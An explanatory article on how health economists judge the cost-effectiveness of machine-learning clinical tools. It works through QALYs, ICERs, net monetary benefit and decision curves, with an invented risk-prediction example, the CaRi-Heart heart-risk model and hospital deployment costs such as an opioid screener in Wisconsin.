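# The cost-effectiveness of machine-learning tools in clinical care

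## How health economists judge whether a clinical algorithm is worth its cost

Health economists study how societies use limited money, staff and equipment to improve health. One of their main methods is economic evaluation, which compares the health that a treatment, test or piece of software adds with the cost it adds. Economists now apply this method to clinical software that uses machine learning, which derives its rules from past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. Hospitals and public health services can use the results to decide whether to buy such software and how much to pay for it.

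A machine-learning (ML) tool is software that uses a model trained on data to produce an output for a patient, and that clinicians use or that replaces a step in care. An alarm that sounds when a patient's pulse passes a limit chosen by a committee is not an ML tool. The model is usually only part of what a hospital buys. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Challenges of Evaluating AI Interventions in Healthcare*, the health economist Angel Varghese compares it to the engine of a larger digital product. The cost-effectiveness calculation has to cover the whole product, including its link to patient records and the training of staff.

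Some ML tools help to interpret images, such as the computed tomography (CT) scans used to screen people at high risk of lung cancer. Others make predictions, such as a US model that uses electronic records to estimate hospital patients' risk of pressure sores. An evaluation of that model was one of 20 economic evaluations that Voets, Veltman and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Ambient scribes listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. They mainly affect doctors' time and the hospital's billing, and patients' health only indirectly, if at all, so methods that start from health are awkward to apply to them.

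### Measuring the health gained

The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equal to it. Economists give each state of health a utility, a number on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, and multiply it by the time a person spends in that state:

QALYs = sum over all health states of (years in the state × utility of the state)

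Four years at a utility of 0.5 equal two quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the same as two years in full health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses technologies for the National Health Service in England, wants patients to report their own health. For adults, it prefers the EQ-5D questionnaire. The utilities assigned to those reports come from the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public.

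The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) lets a health service compare a sepsis alert with a hip operation in a single unit, but it relies on assumptions. One of them, constant proportional trade-off, is that people would give up the same fraction of their remaining life for better health whether they have two years left or forty. Where there is evidence that such an assumption does not hold, NICE accepts other measures of health alongside the QALY.

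### Setting the terms of the comparison

A tool is cost-effective only relative to a comparator, which is the care patients would get without the tool. For devices and digital products, NICE looks for established NHS practice as the comparator, which can mean no activity.

*Economic evaluation*, the UK government's guidance for makers of digital health products, uses a small example to show why analysts should compare a product's extra cost with its extra benefit. A product already in use finds 10 cases of type 2 diabetes. An extended version finds 12 and costs £60,000 more, so the two extra cases cost £30,000 each. Dividing the £60,000 by all 12 cases would give a misleading £5,000 a case, because the existing product was already finding 10 of them.

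The comparator also has to resemble real practice. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, an article on studies of diagnostic accuracy, discusses a 2022 evaluation that found AI-assisted CT screening for lung cancer cost-effective over 20 years, compared with radiologists reading the scans. The evaluation took its accuracy figures from a single study, in which the software beat the radiologists at the initial screening but only matched them once they could look at a patient's earlier scans. The evaluation left this finding out, so it does not show what the software would be worth in repeat rounds, when radiologists normally have earlier scans.

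An evaluation's perspective determines whether it counts costs and benefits to the hospital, the payer, the health system or society. NICE counts costs to the NHS and personal social services. It leaves out gains and losses in people's paid work because it sees its job as getting the most health from a fixed budget. The choice of perspective can reverse a result. *Economic Evaluation of Digital Health Interventions* (Gomes, Murray and Raftery, 2022) describes a web-based programme (not an ML tool) that helped women recover from gynaecological surgery and return to work. With costs to society included, the programme cost £647 less than usual care. But lost productivity made up £8,443 of the £12,266 total, and the saving came from reducing that loss, so a payer that counts only health care costs might have seen no saving.

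Gomes and colleagues conclude that the health-service perspective and the QALY are unlikely to suit digital products. Their argument mostly concerns products that support behaviour change, and they grant that diagnostic and monitoring software is much closer to an ordinary medical device. NICE's narrower perspective probably misses little of the benefit of a tool that predicts deterioration on a ward, but it misses more for a scribe, because patients' QALYs do not include the benefit to doctors of being less exhausted.

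Two further choices concern time. The time horizon is the number of years over which the economist counts costs and health effects. NICE wants it long enough to take in every important difference between the options, which means a lifetime if the tool changes who survives. Many evaluations have stopped much sooner: of the 20 in the review by Voets and colleagues, 13 covered a year or less. Discounting gives later costs and health effects less weight than present ones, at a fixed rate a year. With a rate r, an amount X that arises t years from now has this present value:

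present value = X ÷ (1 + r)^t

NICE discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5% a year, so £100 due in ten years counts as about £71 today, and a QALY gained in ten years counts as about 0.71 of a QALY gained today.

### From costs and QALYs to a decision

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra health it gives, compared with the next best alternative:

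ICER = (cost with the tool − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the tool − QALYs with the comparator)

If the tool costs less and gives more health, it dominates the comparator and nobody needs the ratio. If it costs more and gives more, the decision maker sets the ICER against a cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per QALY that it normally accepts. In its manual for devices and digital tools, NICE generally counts an ICER below £20,000 per QALY as cost-effective and wants an increasingly strong case above that. (In technology appraisals, its route for new medicines, it now works with £25,000 and £35,000.)

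Ratios behave badly below zero. A tool that saves £100,000 and adds 10 QALYs has an ICER of −£10,000. So has a tool that costs £100,000 more and loses 10 QALYs, though one is a bargain and the other does harm at a price. Confidence intervals around a ratio run into related trouble, which was the starting point for Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*. Their remedy was to drop the ratio and put costs and health in the same unit. In money, as York Health Economics Consortium's *Net monetary benefit* (2016) sets it out, the formula is:

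net monetary benefit = (extra QALYs × threshold) − extra cost

An option is worth adopting if its net monetary benefit is above zero and no alternative has a higher one. Dividing this figure by the cost-effectiveness threshold gives the net health benefit in QALYs. If the threshold accurately reflects how much health the same money would have produced elsewhere, the net health benefit is the health that patients gain from the tool minus that forgone health.

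### An invented example

Suppose that a hospital group with 20,000 admissions a year buys a risk-prediction tool. The comparator is the group's current care without the tool. The group spends a one-off £400,000 in start-up costs to buy, test, connect and introduce the tool. It then spends £200,000 a year to run it, including £60,000 on upkeep such as monitoring, repair, recalibration and updates. Patients gain an average of 0.001 QALY per admission. For simplicity, the example assumes that other costs of care stay the same, though they would probably change because extra treatment costs money and shorter stays save it.

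Over five years, without discounting, the sums are these:

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost | paid once | £400,000 |
| Running cost | 5 × £200,000 | £1,000,000 |
| of which upkeep | 5 × £60,000 | £300,000 |
| Total extra cost | £400,000 + £1,000,000 | £1,400,000 |
| Health gained | 5 × 20,000 admissions × 0.001 | 100 QALYs |
| ICER | £1,400,000 ÷ 100 | £14,000 per QALY |
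| Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY | 100 × £20,000 − £1,400,000 | £600,000 |

The tool costs £14 per admission and produces health gains worth £20 at the threshold of £20,000 per QALY. In total, it costs £1.4 million and produces 100 QALYs. The same money would have produced 70 QALYs if spent elsewhere, so the net health benefit is 30 QALYs.

A thousandth of a QALY is just under nine hours of full health. This is an average over a few patients whom a timely warning saves from serious harm and many for whom it changes nothing. The average would be the same if one patient in a thousand gained a full year of full health and the rest gained nothing. The favourable result depends on this small average gain. At 0.0007 QALY per admission, the net monetary benefit is zero, and few trials, if any, could distinguish 0.0007 from 0.001.

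### Other kinds of economic evaluation

Strictly, an analysis that measures health in QALYs is a cost-utility analysis. Many people also call it a cost-effectiveness analysis, but in the narrow sense that term means an analysis that measures health in clinical units. *Cost effectiveness analysis*, a page in the UK government's guidance, gives blood pressure and cardiovascular events as typical examples. Clinical units are easier to collect, but a cost per pressure sore avoided does not help a payer choose between the tool and more physiotherapists.

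In cost-benefit analysis, economists put a money value on every effect, including health, so they can count benefits such as convenience or an earlier return to work. They often do this by finding out what people would be willing to pay. The answers may vary with people's socio-economic status, according to *Cost benefit analysis*, from the same guidance. Some studies labelled cost-benefit analyses also count far fewer effects than the label suggests. The guidance's own example is a study of a telehealth programme in Houston, again not an ML tool, that steered non-emergency patients away from emergency departments. The researchers found a net gain of $167 per patient, or $928,113 over 12 months. They took the perspective of the emergency services and counted only financial effects, so the result does not reflect whether patients fared better or worse.

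In a cost-minimisation analysis, the economist assumes that the options give equal health and looks for the cheapest. NICE uses a similar method, cost comparison, for technologies that are likely to give similar or greater health at similar or lower cost, such as a test that rules out disease sooner but is about as accurate as the old one. Cost minimisation was the most common form of analysis in the review by Voets and colleagues, with 8 of the 20 studies, half of them from the hospital's perspective. Only three of the 20 used QALYs. Cost minimisation is a poor fit for most ML tools because equal health must first be demonstrated. Software that reads scans faster, for example, may also miss different cancers. The method also ignores any health gains, so it would reject the invented tool, which adds £1.4 million in costs and saves nothing.

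Budget-impact analysis assesses whether a payer can afford a tool by estimating its total effect on spending each year, regardless of the health patients gain. *Artificial intelligence in the biomechanics of knee osteoarthritis*, a 2026 review, recommends estimating the eligible population, the rate of adoption, the cost of implementation and the short-term financial consequences. In the invented example, if the start-up bill falls in the first year, the group needs £600,000 that year and £200,000 in each of the next four. If it cannot raise the £600,000, it cannot adopt the tool, even if the ICER is favourable.

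None of these forms of analysis suits scribes well. In *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026) plan to combine a cost-benefit analysis, a budget-impact model and a cost-consequence analysis in four NHS trusts. A cost-consequence analysis lists the costs and each kind of effect separately, without adding them up. Their primary outcome is documentation time, and they will not measure patients' experience directly. They expect to publish in February 2027. Because the effects are listed separately, economists do not have to invent a QALY gain for a shorter working day, but the buyer must then weigh the effects against the costs.

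### A hospital's return and the health system's gain

Hospital managers have reason to look at return on investment, the money that comes back for each pound they spend. In the invented example, the group earns nothing extra and its other costs do not fall, so as an investment the tool loses the whole £1.4 million. To a health system that values a QALY at £20,000, the same tool produces health worth £2 million, or £1.43 for each pound spent. Both calculations are correct, so a hospital that has to balance its budget may turn down a tool that the health system should want.

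An AI scribe can pay for itself by increasing what doctors bill. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, and compared how the two groups' billing changed. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week than the others, the units US insurers use to price doctors' work, and had 0.80 more patient visits. At 2025 Medicare rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor, so the hospital gains financially if a scribe costs less than that. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so some of the difference may be due to differences between the doctors who adopted one and those who didn't.

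It is much less clear whether the health system benefits, because the $3,044 is income to the hospital but spending for whoever pays the bill. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, trace the bill to taxpayers, employers and workers, and expect insurers to recover much of the money. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began cutting many high-level claims by one level unless the notes clearly support them. Patients may benefit if the extra billing units represent extra care, but if they represent fuller coding of the same care, total spending rises without directly improving health. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell which it was, but there is a hint in the percentages UCSF published: billing units rose by 5.8% and visits by 2.8%, so extra visits at the average rate would explain about half of the increase, and the rest has to come from higher billing per visit. Researchers at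 the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are now studying how scribes affect total health spending.

Reported returns on ML tools may combine savings in staff time with revenue from downstream procedures, according to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review. A scan-reading tool that sends more patients to surgery earns money for a hospital that charges per operation, but those operations are a cost to the health system. For the health system, the tool is worth having only if the extra operations make enough patients better.

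### How a tool differs from a drug

An ML tool differs from a drug in ways that affect every term in the formulas. A drug has a price per patient, but most of a tool's costs are fixed, and Gomes and colleagues put the cost of supplying a digital product to one more user at close to zero. A tool's cost per patient therefore depends on the number of patients. Its effect depends on what staff do with its output, whereas a drug acts on whoever takes it. Varghese, for example, describes a prostate cancer grading tool that was meant to save specialists time but that they used as a second reading. Unlike a drug, a tool can also change after purchase, because its accuracy can rise with updates or fall through drift as patients, practice and equipment change. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* points out that most economic evaluations nevertheless treat accuracy as constant.

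## From accurate predictions to better health

Patients in the invented example gain an average of 0.001 QALY per admission. A patient benefits only if the tool flags that they are about to deteriorate, a clinician sees the flag and acts on it, a treatment is available in time, and the treatment works.

### How losses multiply

Suppose that 500 of the group's 20,000 patients a year deteriorate and the other 19,500 do not. Suppose also that, without the tool, staff would notice all 500 too late to help.

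| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | | 500 |
| The tool flags them | 80% | 400 |
| A clinician sees the flag and acts | 50% | 200 |
| Treatment can start in time | 80% | 160 |
| Treatment prevents the harm | 12.5% | 20 |

If each of the 20 patients gains one QALY, the total gain is 20 QALYs a year, or 0.001 per admission, as before. The tool finds four out of five of the patients it should, but only one in 25 of them ends up healthier.

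Each share applies only to the patients who got through the previous step, so small shortfalls compound. If the first three shares are 70%, 40% and 70%, no single step has fallen far short, but about 12 patients a year benefit instead of 20. The ICER then rises from £14,000 to about £22,900 per QALY, above the £20,000 threshold.

The same arithmetic helps a hospital decide what to improve. A better model that flags 90% of the 500 would raise the gain to 22.5 QALYs a year. Keeping the old model but getting clinicians to act on 75% of its flags would raise the gain to 30.

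In real hospitals, staff already notice some deteriorating patients in time, and these may be the easiest ones for a model to flag. A tool that flags 80% of all deteriorating patients could therefore flag far fewer than 80% of those staff would miss, who are the only patients it can help.

### Where to set the cut-off

Many tools give every patient a score, such as a 12% risk of deteriorating, and somebody has to choose the cut-off at which a score becomes a flag. Sensitivity is the share of patients who will deteriorate whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of the remaining patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. A lower cut-off catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also sets off more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Here are three possible settings for the invented tool, with the one used so far in the middle:

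| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients caught | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk | 90% | 86% | 450 | 50 | 2,730 |
| 10% risk | 80% | 90% | 400 | 100 | 1,950 |
| 20% risk | 50% | 96% | 250 | 250 | 780 |

Even with a specificity of 90%, staff get almost five false alarms for every patient caught, because 39 in 40 patients would not deteriorate. Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 5% catches 50 more patients and adds 780 false alarms, about 16 for each extra patient caught.

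Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a flag. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, contrast statins, where a low cut-off makes sense because unnecessary treatment does relatively little harm, with major cancer surgery, where unnecessary treatment does a lot of harm. A lower cut-off can also lead clinicians to act on a smaller share of flags. If they act on 50% of flags when there are 2,350 a year but only 40% when there are 3,180, they respond to 180 deteriorating patients instead of 200, and the more sensitive setting helps fewer people.

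### Decision curve analysis

Decision curve analysis puts a number on this trade. It starts from the risk, t, at which a clinician or patient would be undecided between treating and not treating. Someone who is undecided at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts for a ninth of a caught patient. For n patients, the formula is:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

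With t at 10%, the invented tool's net benefit is 400 ÷ 20,000 − (1,950 ÷ 20,000) × 1/9, or about 0.0092. This is equivalent to catching 9.2 patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. With the same 1/9 weight on false alarms, the net benefit is 7.3 per 1,000 at the 5% cut-off and 8.2 at the 20% cut-off, so 10% is the best of the three. The net benefit is zero for treating nobody and −83 per 1,000 for treating everybody. A decision curve plots net benefit against t, and a model is clinically useful at a given t only if its curve lies above the lines for treating everybody and treating nobody.

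The method sets the cut-off equal to t. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10 in 100 patients with a score of 10% go on to deteriorate. If a model overstates risk, a cut-off of 10% flags patients whose real risk is below 10%. Millard and colleagues showed in simulated data that recalibrating the scores, without changing the underlying model, could substantially raise net benefit at cut-offs between 10% and 60%.

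Simple algebra connects this measure with the net monetary benefit of an economic evaluation. Let B be the money value of catching one patient, and set t ÷ (1 − t) equal to the cost of a false alarm divided by B. Then:

net monetary benefit per patient = B × net benefit − cost of the tool per patient

In the invented example, catching 400 patients a year yields 20 QALYs, worth £400,000 at the threshold, so B, the value of catching one patient, is £1,000. If a false alarm really costs a ninth of that, or £111 in staff time, tests and harm, the tool's net benefit is worth about £183,000 a year, but the tool costs an average of £280,000 a year. The group would therefore lose about £97,000 a year, in money and the money value of health, by buying the tool, even though it lies well above both lines on the decision curve.

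The favourable result in the first section, £600,000 over five years, depended on false alarms costing nothing. It disappears once each one costs about £62. (If false alarms truly cost nothing, the group could treat everybody and wouldn't need a tool.)

Decision curve analysis therefore leaves out the price of the tool, how often staff respond to it and how much their responses improve health. Its advantage is that it needs only accuracy data and a judgement about t. It can rule out a tool early, because a tool with a negative net benefit is not worth having even if it is free.

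### Modelling a lifetime: the case of CaRi-Heart

A chain of percentages is too simple to model a patient who might have a heart attack ten years after a scan, survive it and later have a stroke. For such cases, economists often use a decision tree for the test and the choice of treatment, then a Markov model for the years afterwards. *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* (Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with CaRi-Heart, an ML tool from Caristo Diagnostics.

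CaRi-Heart analyses the coronary artery CT scans that the NHS uses to investigate chest pain. Doctors mainly check these scans for seriously narrowed arteries, which about 80% of patients don't have. CaRi-Heart also measures changes in the fat around the arteries, a sign of inflammation. It combines this measurement with the amount of plaque and risk factors such as smoking to estimate the patient's risk of dying from heart disease within eight years, then classifies that risk as low-to-medium, high or very high.

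A decision tree sets out one-off choices and chance events as branches, each with a probability. This tree first splits patients between ordinary care and ordinary care plus CaRi-Heart. It then divides them by whether they have a seriously narrowed artery, by risk group, and finally by whether the CaRi-Heart result leads a doctor to start a statin, raise the dose or change nothing.

The probabilities on the last branches came from a survey of 744 patients at four NHS hospital trusts. Clinicians wrote down a treatment plan after reading the usual scan report and risk score, then read the CaRi-Heart report and recorded whether it changed the plan. It led them to start or step up treatment for 45% of patients. In a separate study of 1,214 patients, the researchers compared CaRi-Heart with perfect adherence to NICE's guidelines. Following CaRi-Heart would have meant new or stronger treatment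 beyond the guidelines for 39% of patients.

At the end of the tree, patients enter the Markov model. Each patient is in one of seven health states: no seriously narrowed artery, narrowed artery, heart attack, stroke, heart failure, death from heart disease or death from another cause. Patients can change states only once per cycle, which lasts three months in this model. Each possible move has a probability, and each state has a cost and a utility. The computer moves the whole cohort and adds up the costs and QALYs in each of 120 cycles, which cover 30 years.

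Tsiachristas and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a cohort of 3,393 patients, followed for a median of 7.7 years, who had 706 heart attacks, strokes, heart failures and cardiac deaths. That is very roughly 0.7% per patient per three-month cycle. If 1,000 people face that risk and nothing else kills them, 993 are free of such an event after one cycle and about 430 after 120 cycles, or 30 years. With a treatment that cuts the risk by a fifth, the figures are about 994 and 510, so the difference grows from one or two people to about 80.

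The researchers could not measure the effect of the extra treatment in the three patient groups, so they took the effect of statins from a meta-analysis of 26 randomised trials with 170,000 participants. They assumed that 40 mg of atorvastatin lowers LDL cholesterol by 48% and 80 mg by 53%. From the patients' starting level of 3.7 mmol/L, beginning treatment lowers LDL by about 1.8 mmol/L, and doubling the dose lowers it by only another 0.2. Most of the modelled benefit must therefore come from patients who start a statin. According to NICE's *Review decision* (2025), they made up 24% of the 744 patients, while 13% had a dose increase and 8% had other treatments.

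Over a lifetime, the model gives 14.09 QALYs per patient with CaRi-Heart and 13.88 without. Among 5,000 simulated patients there are 96 fewer heart attacks (11%) and 129 fewer cardiac deaths (12%), and strokes and heart failure each fall by 4%. Ordinary care costs £7,270 per patient. The researchers tested three prices for the analysis of a scan:

| Price per scan | Lifetime cost with CaRi-Heart | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER |
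|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | £7,563 | £293 | 0.21 | £1,371 |
| £500 | £7,762 | £493 | 0.21 | £2,307 |
| £700 | £7,962 | £693 | 0.21 | £3,244 |

The extra cost is always about £7 less than the price of the scan analysis, so the savings from avoided illness slightly exceed CaRi-Heart's other added costs. At £700, a gain of about 0.035 QALY would meet a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. This is a sixth of the modelled gain, so CaRi-Heart would still meet the threshold even if the model greatly overstated the benefit.

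### Weak links in the CaRi-Heart model

The survey recorded what clinicians said they would do, and the main analysis assumed full compliance. Asking doctors whether a new report changes their plan may also encourage them to say yes. But the figures have some independent support. *Coronary inflammation and AI-Risk scores from cardiovascular computed tomography* (Henry, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar before-and-after comparison with 164 patients at Jersey General Hospital. Clinicians changed treatment for 33%, in every case by starting a statin or raising the dose. The matching figure from the survey of 744 is 37%, which is closer to the Jersey result than the survey's overall 45%. Even so, 30 of the 79 Jersey patients whom CaRi-Heart put in the high or very high group had no change in treatment.

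In newer figures from an NHS pilot with more than 1,600 participants, about half received a first statin prescription or a higher dose after the analysis, according to Oxford BRC's announcement *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*. Oxford BRC is a research centre that backed the work behind the tool. Prescriptions are better evidence than stated plans, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the patients would have received a statin anyway.

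That number has probably grown since the survey, which took place in 2021 and 2022. In December 2023, NICE told doctors not to rule out statins just because a patient's ten-year risk was below 10%, and almost 900,000 more people in England received a recommended cholesterol drug in 2023–24 than in the year before. NICE warned that CaRi-Heart's ICER may rise as a result, because the tool can add less when more patients are already on treatment.

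The evidence that treatment improves health is weaker still, because nobody has observed this effect in patients treated on the basis of a CaRi-Heart result. The trials behind the statin estimate grouped people by conventional risk, and it is uncertain whether statins work equally well in groups that CaRi-Heart defines partly by inflammation. Tsiachristas and colleagues cite an earlier cohort in which high inflammation readings were associated with a nearly 19-fold risk of cardiac death among patients who did not start a statin, and a threefold risk among those who did. However, this comparison comes from a subgroup of an observational study, and patients who start a statin may differ in other ways from those who don't.

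A randomised trial of the whole pathway would measure all the links at once. SCOT-HEART was such a trial for the scan itself. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) describes its ten-year results, in which 6.6% of patients whose care was guided by a coronary CT scan had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 8.2% with standard care. The scanned patients also took more preventive drugs, which probably explains much of the difference. So better information about the arteries can improve health by changing what doctors prescribe. These results don't show whether CaRi-Heart adds to the scan's benefit, and Qin and colleagues found no randomised trial with clinical endpoints for any AI analysis of these scans.

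The studies under way may not show whether CaRi-Heart's predictions improve patients' health. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026) lists two in the United States, one with about 15,000 planned participants, and both measure changes in clinicians' decisions. NICE rejected the tool for routine use in 2023 and recommended it on 2 December 2026, still without a trial of its effect on patients' health.

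Tsiachristas and colleagues tested pessimistic assumptions one at a time, at the £700 price. Halving the effect of statins gave an ICER of £6,592, and halving the number of patients the tool reclassifies gave £6,522. (The paper's text gives £5,522 for the second, but only the higher figure fits its costs and QALYs.) They also ran 1,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the ICER stayed well below £20,000 in all of them. But losses at successive steps compound. With both halvings together, the gain falls to about 0.05 QALY and the ICER rises to roughly £14,000. If half of that gain also disappears because patients stop taking their tablets or would have had them anyway, the ICER is about £27,000. It is reassuring that overturning the result would take several serious shortfalls at once, but testing one assumption at a time can't show how large those combined shortfalls would have to be.

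Six of the paper's authors were affiliated with Caristo, a company spun out of the University of Oxford, and the survey also came from the developers' research group. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but they matter most where the model depends on judgement, such as the choice of what to count. However, the researchers made the simplifying assumption that a first heart attack does not raise the risk of a second, which probably understates the value of preventing the first, and so the value of the tool.

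### False positives and overdiagnosis

A flag can harm a patient's health as well as improve it. In the invented example, the tool loses all its value if each false alarm costs £62, which is equivalent to about 0.003 QALY, or a little over a day of full health. Some patients could easily lose more than that from an unnecessary drug or a fall on the way to an unnecessary scan, though most false alarms would probably not harm the patient.

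False flags are hard to identify when a tool estimates long-term risk. Of 100 patients with a correctly estimated 10% risk of cardiac death within eight years, 90 will not die that way, and nobody can pick them out in advance. CaRi-Heart's cut-offs add to the difficulty. The tool puts patients in the very high group if their estimated risk is at least 10%, or if their inflammation reading in either of two main arteries is above the 90th percentile for their age and sex, however low their estimated risk. In Jersey, the average estimated risk was 2.5%, yet 48% of the patients ended up in the high or very high group. A cut-off should depend on whether the benefit of treatment exceeds the harm, which a doctor can't judge from a percentile because it shows only how unusual a reading is.

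The possible harms NICE lists include anxiety, statin intolerance and requests for repeat scans, which expose patients to more radiation. The CaRi-Heart model has no health states for these harms. If being on a statin lowered utility by 0.01 for everyone who started one, the discounted loss over 30 years would be at most 0.045 QALY per scanned patient, about a fifth of the modelled gain. That loss would not change the verdict on its own.

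Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which a tool or test correctly finds a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Millard and colleagues discuss prostate cancer screening, where a substantial share of the cancers found would cause no symptoms in the patient's lifetime. These patients still face the risks of a biopsy and perhaps of treatment. Such a case counts as a success in an accuracy study because the biopsy confirms the cancer. It raises the tool's measured sensitivity and counts fully as a true positive in a decision curve.

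Older men are more likely to be overdiagnosed and have fewer years of life to gain, so there is a case for using a higher cut-off for them. Evidence comparing age-specific cut-offs with a single one is lacking. In a Markov model, economists can represent harmless cancers as a separate state, in which patients bear the costs and side effects of treatment but do not live longer.

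## The cost of building a tool and installing it in a hospital

A hospital pays a good part of a tool's cost before any patient benefits. The invented hospital group pays £400,000 in start-up costs, which is £4 of the total £14 cost per admission over five years and 100,000 admissions. Each year, the tool produces health worth £400,000 and costs £200,000 to run, so the group has to use it for two years to recover the start-up costs.

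### What a hospital pays for before launch

A team that builds its own tool first extracts data from patients' records and labels it, which means recording, for each past patient, the answer that the model should learn to give. In *Development of an artificial intelligence algorithm for automated detection*, Okken, Wanders and colleagues (2026) describe this work at St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands, where they built a tool that searches records for complications of heart procedures, such as strokes and bleeding. They held workshops with clinicians to work out what traces each complication leaves in a record, then wrote search rules that deliberately picked out too many patients. Two of the researchers read the selected files independently, and a third helped with the ambiguous ones. The team found too few cases of phrenic nerve palsy, an injury that weakens the diaphragm, to train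 a useful model for it, and had to rely on the rules alone.

Training the model takes computing power and people who can check what it has learned. In the Dutch project, the model treated an injection of contrast dye as a sign of stroke. Patients receive the dye for the scan that doctors use to diagnose a stroke, so the injection only showed that a doctor already suspected one. The researchers removed this signal.

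A hospital that buys or borrows a finished model avoids these steps, but it still has to check that the model works on its own patients. In the case of a model that predicts infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, some of the strongest risk factors at one academic hospital appeared to be protective at another (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Learning in Health Care*). Local validation often includes a silent period, in which the tool scores real patients but the staff who treat them don't see the results. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina ran its sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, this way for three months before launching it in the emergency department in November 2018. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the cut-off (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical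 Care*).

Software that counts as a medical device needs regulatory clearance, which a commercial supplier normally obtains, recovering the cost through its price. The Duke team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch qualified as decision support rather than as a diagnostic device. A nurse phoned a doctor about every patient with sepsis or at high risk of it, and the doctor had to confirm the diagnosis before treatment, so the model did not direct care by itself. An arrangement like this may save money before launch, but it takes up staff time on every shift afterwards.

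Procurement is a cost even if the hospital buys nothing. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, describes a national programme to introduce AI for chest imaging in England. Each regional network of hospitals received between four and nine tenders and needed a panel of radiologists, IT specialists and others to score them. Some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the tenders apart. Unsuccessful suppliers then asked for feedback, disputed decisions and in some cases brought legal challenges, which took up more staff time.

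The security review covers what happens to patients' data outside the hospital's own systems. At the University of Wisconsin's hospital, this review caused the longest delay in setting up a tool that reads clinical notes to find patients who may be misusing opioids. The main difficulty was exchanging identifiable records between two companies' cloud services (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023, *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*).

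Their account also shows how much work it takes to connect a model to the electronic record. One program copies each new note from the record to a cloud service. Every 15 minutes, another program finds the medical terms in the new notes and converts them into standard codes. "Heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse", for example, get different codes. The model turns the codes into a risk score. When a clinician opens the patient's chart, the record system requests the score and displays an alert if it is above the cut-off. The team had to build, secure and test each of these links, and a later change at either end of a link can break it.

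Someone then has to decide who receives the output and what they should do with it. At Duke, an earlier alert system had worn out front-line staff without improving patients' outcomes. The Sepsis Watch team therefore had rapid response nurses monitor the list of patients on a tablet and phone the emergency doctors. The two groups had rarely worked together, so the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them in the four weeks before launch.

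Staff training comes last. In the English programme, suppliers commonly trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. The main cost is the time staff spend away from other work, which is easy to leave out of an estimate because the hospital receives no invoice for it.

### When to leave out money already spent

A sunk cost is money that nobody can get back. It should not influence later decisions, because it is the same under every option.

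Suppose the invented group has spent its £400,000 and is about to launch the tool when new evidence suggests that patients will gain only 0.0006 QALY per admission, not 0.001. Over five years that is 60 QALYs, worth £1.2 million at the threshold. The whole project costs £1.4 million, so it was not worth starting. But only £1 million of that cost remains, so launching the tool now leaves the group £200,000 better off than abandoning it. A neighbouring group that has spent nothing should not start the same project. If the gain were 0.0004 QALY, worth £800,000, the first group should stop too, even though it has already spent £400,000.

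Whether to count development costs therefore depends on who is deciding and when. A research funder choosing whether to pay for a new model should weigh the full cost of developing it against the health gained across all the hospitals likely to use it. Once the model exists, a hospital deciding whether to install it should leave out what the funder spent.

The developer of a commercial tool recovers the development cost through the price. Suppose a company has spent £5 million on a model and hopes to recover £100,000 from each of 50 hospital groups through licence fees. The £5 million is a sunk cost for the company, but a hospital that has not yet signed the contract can still avoid paying its share. An economist evaluating the purchase should count the whole licence fee without adding a share of the £5 million, because that would count the same money twice.

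The hospital in Wisconsin paid nothing to develop its model, only to put it to use. Researchers had already trained the model, using drug-screening answers from more than 50,000 patients, and had made it freely available.

### The opioid screener in Wisconsin

Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, published an unusually detailed bill for this work. Start-up cost came to $355,700:

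| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff who built the model into the record system | $234,300 |
| Storage and computing | $109,800 |
| Training for hospital staff and addiction specialists | $11,600 |
| Total | $355,700 |

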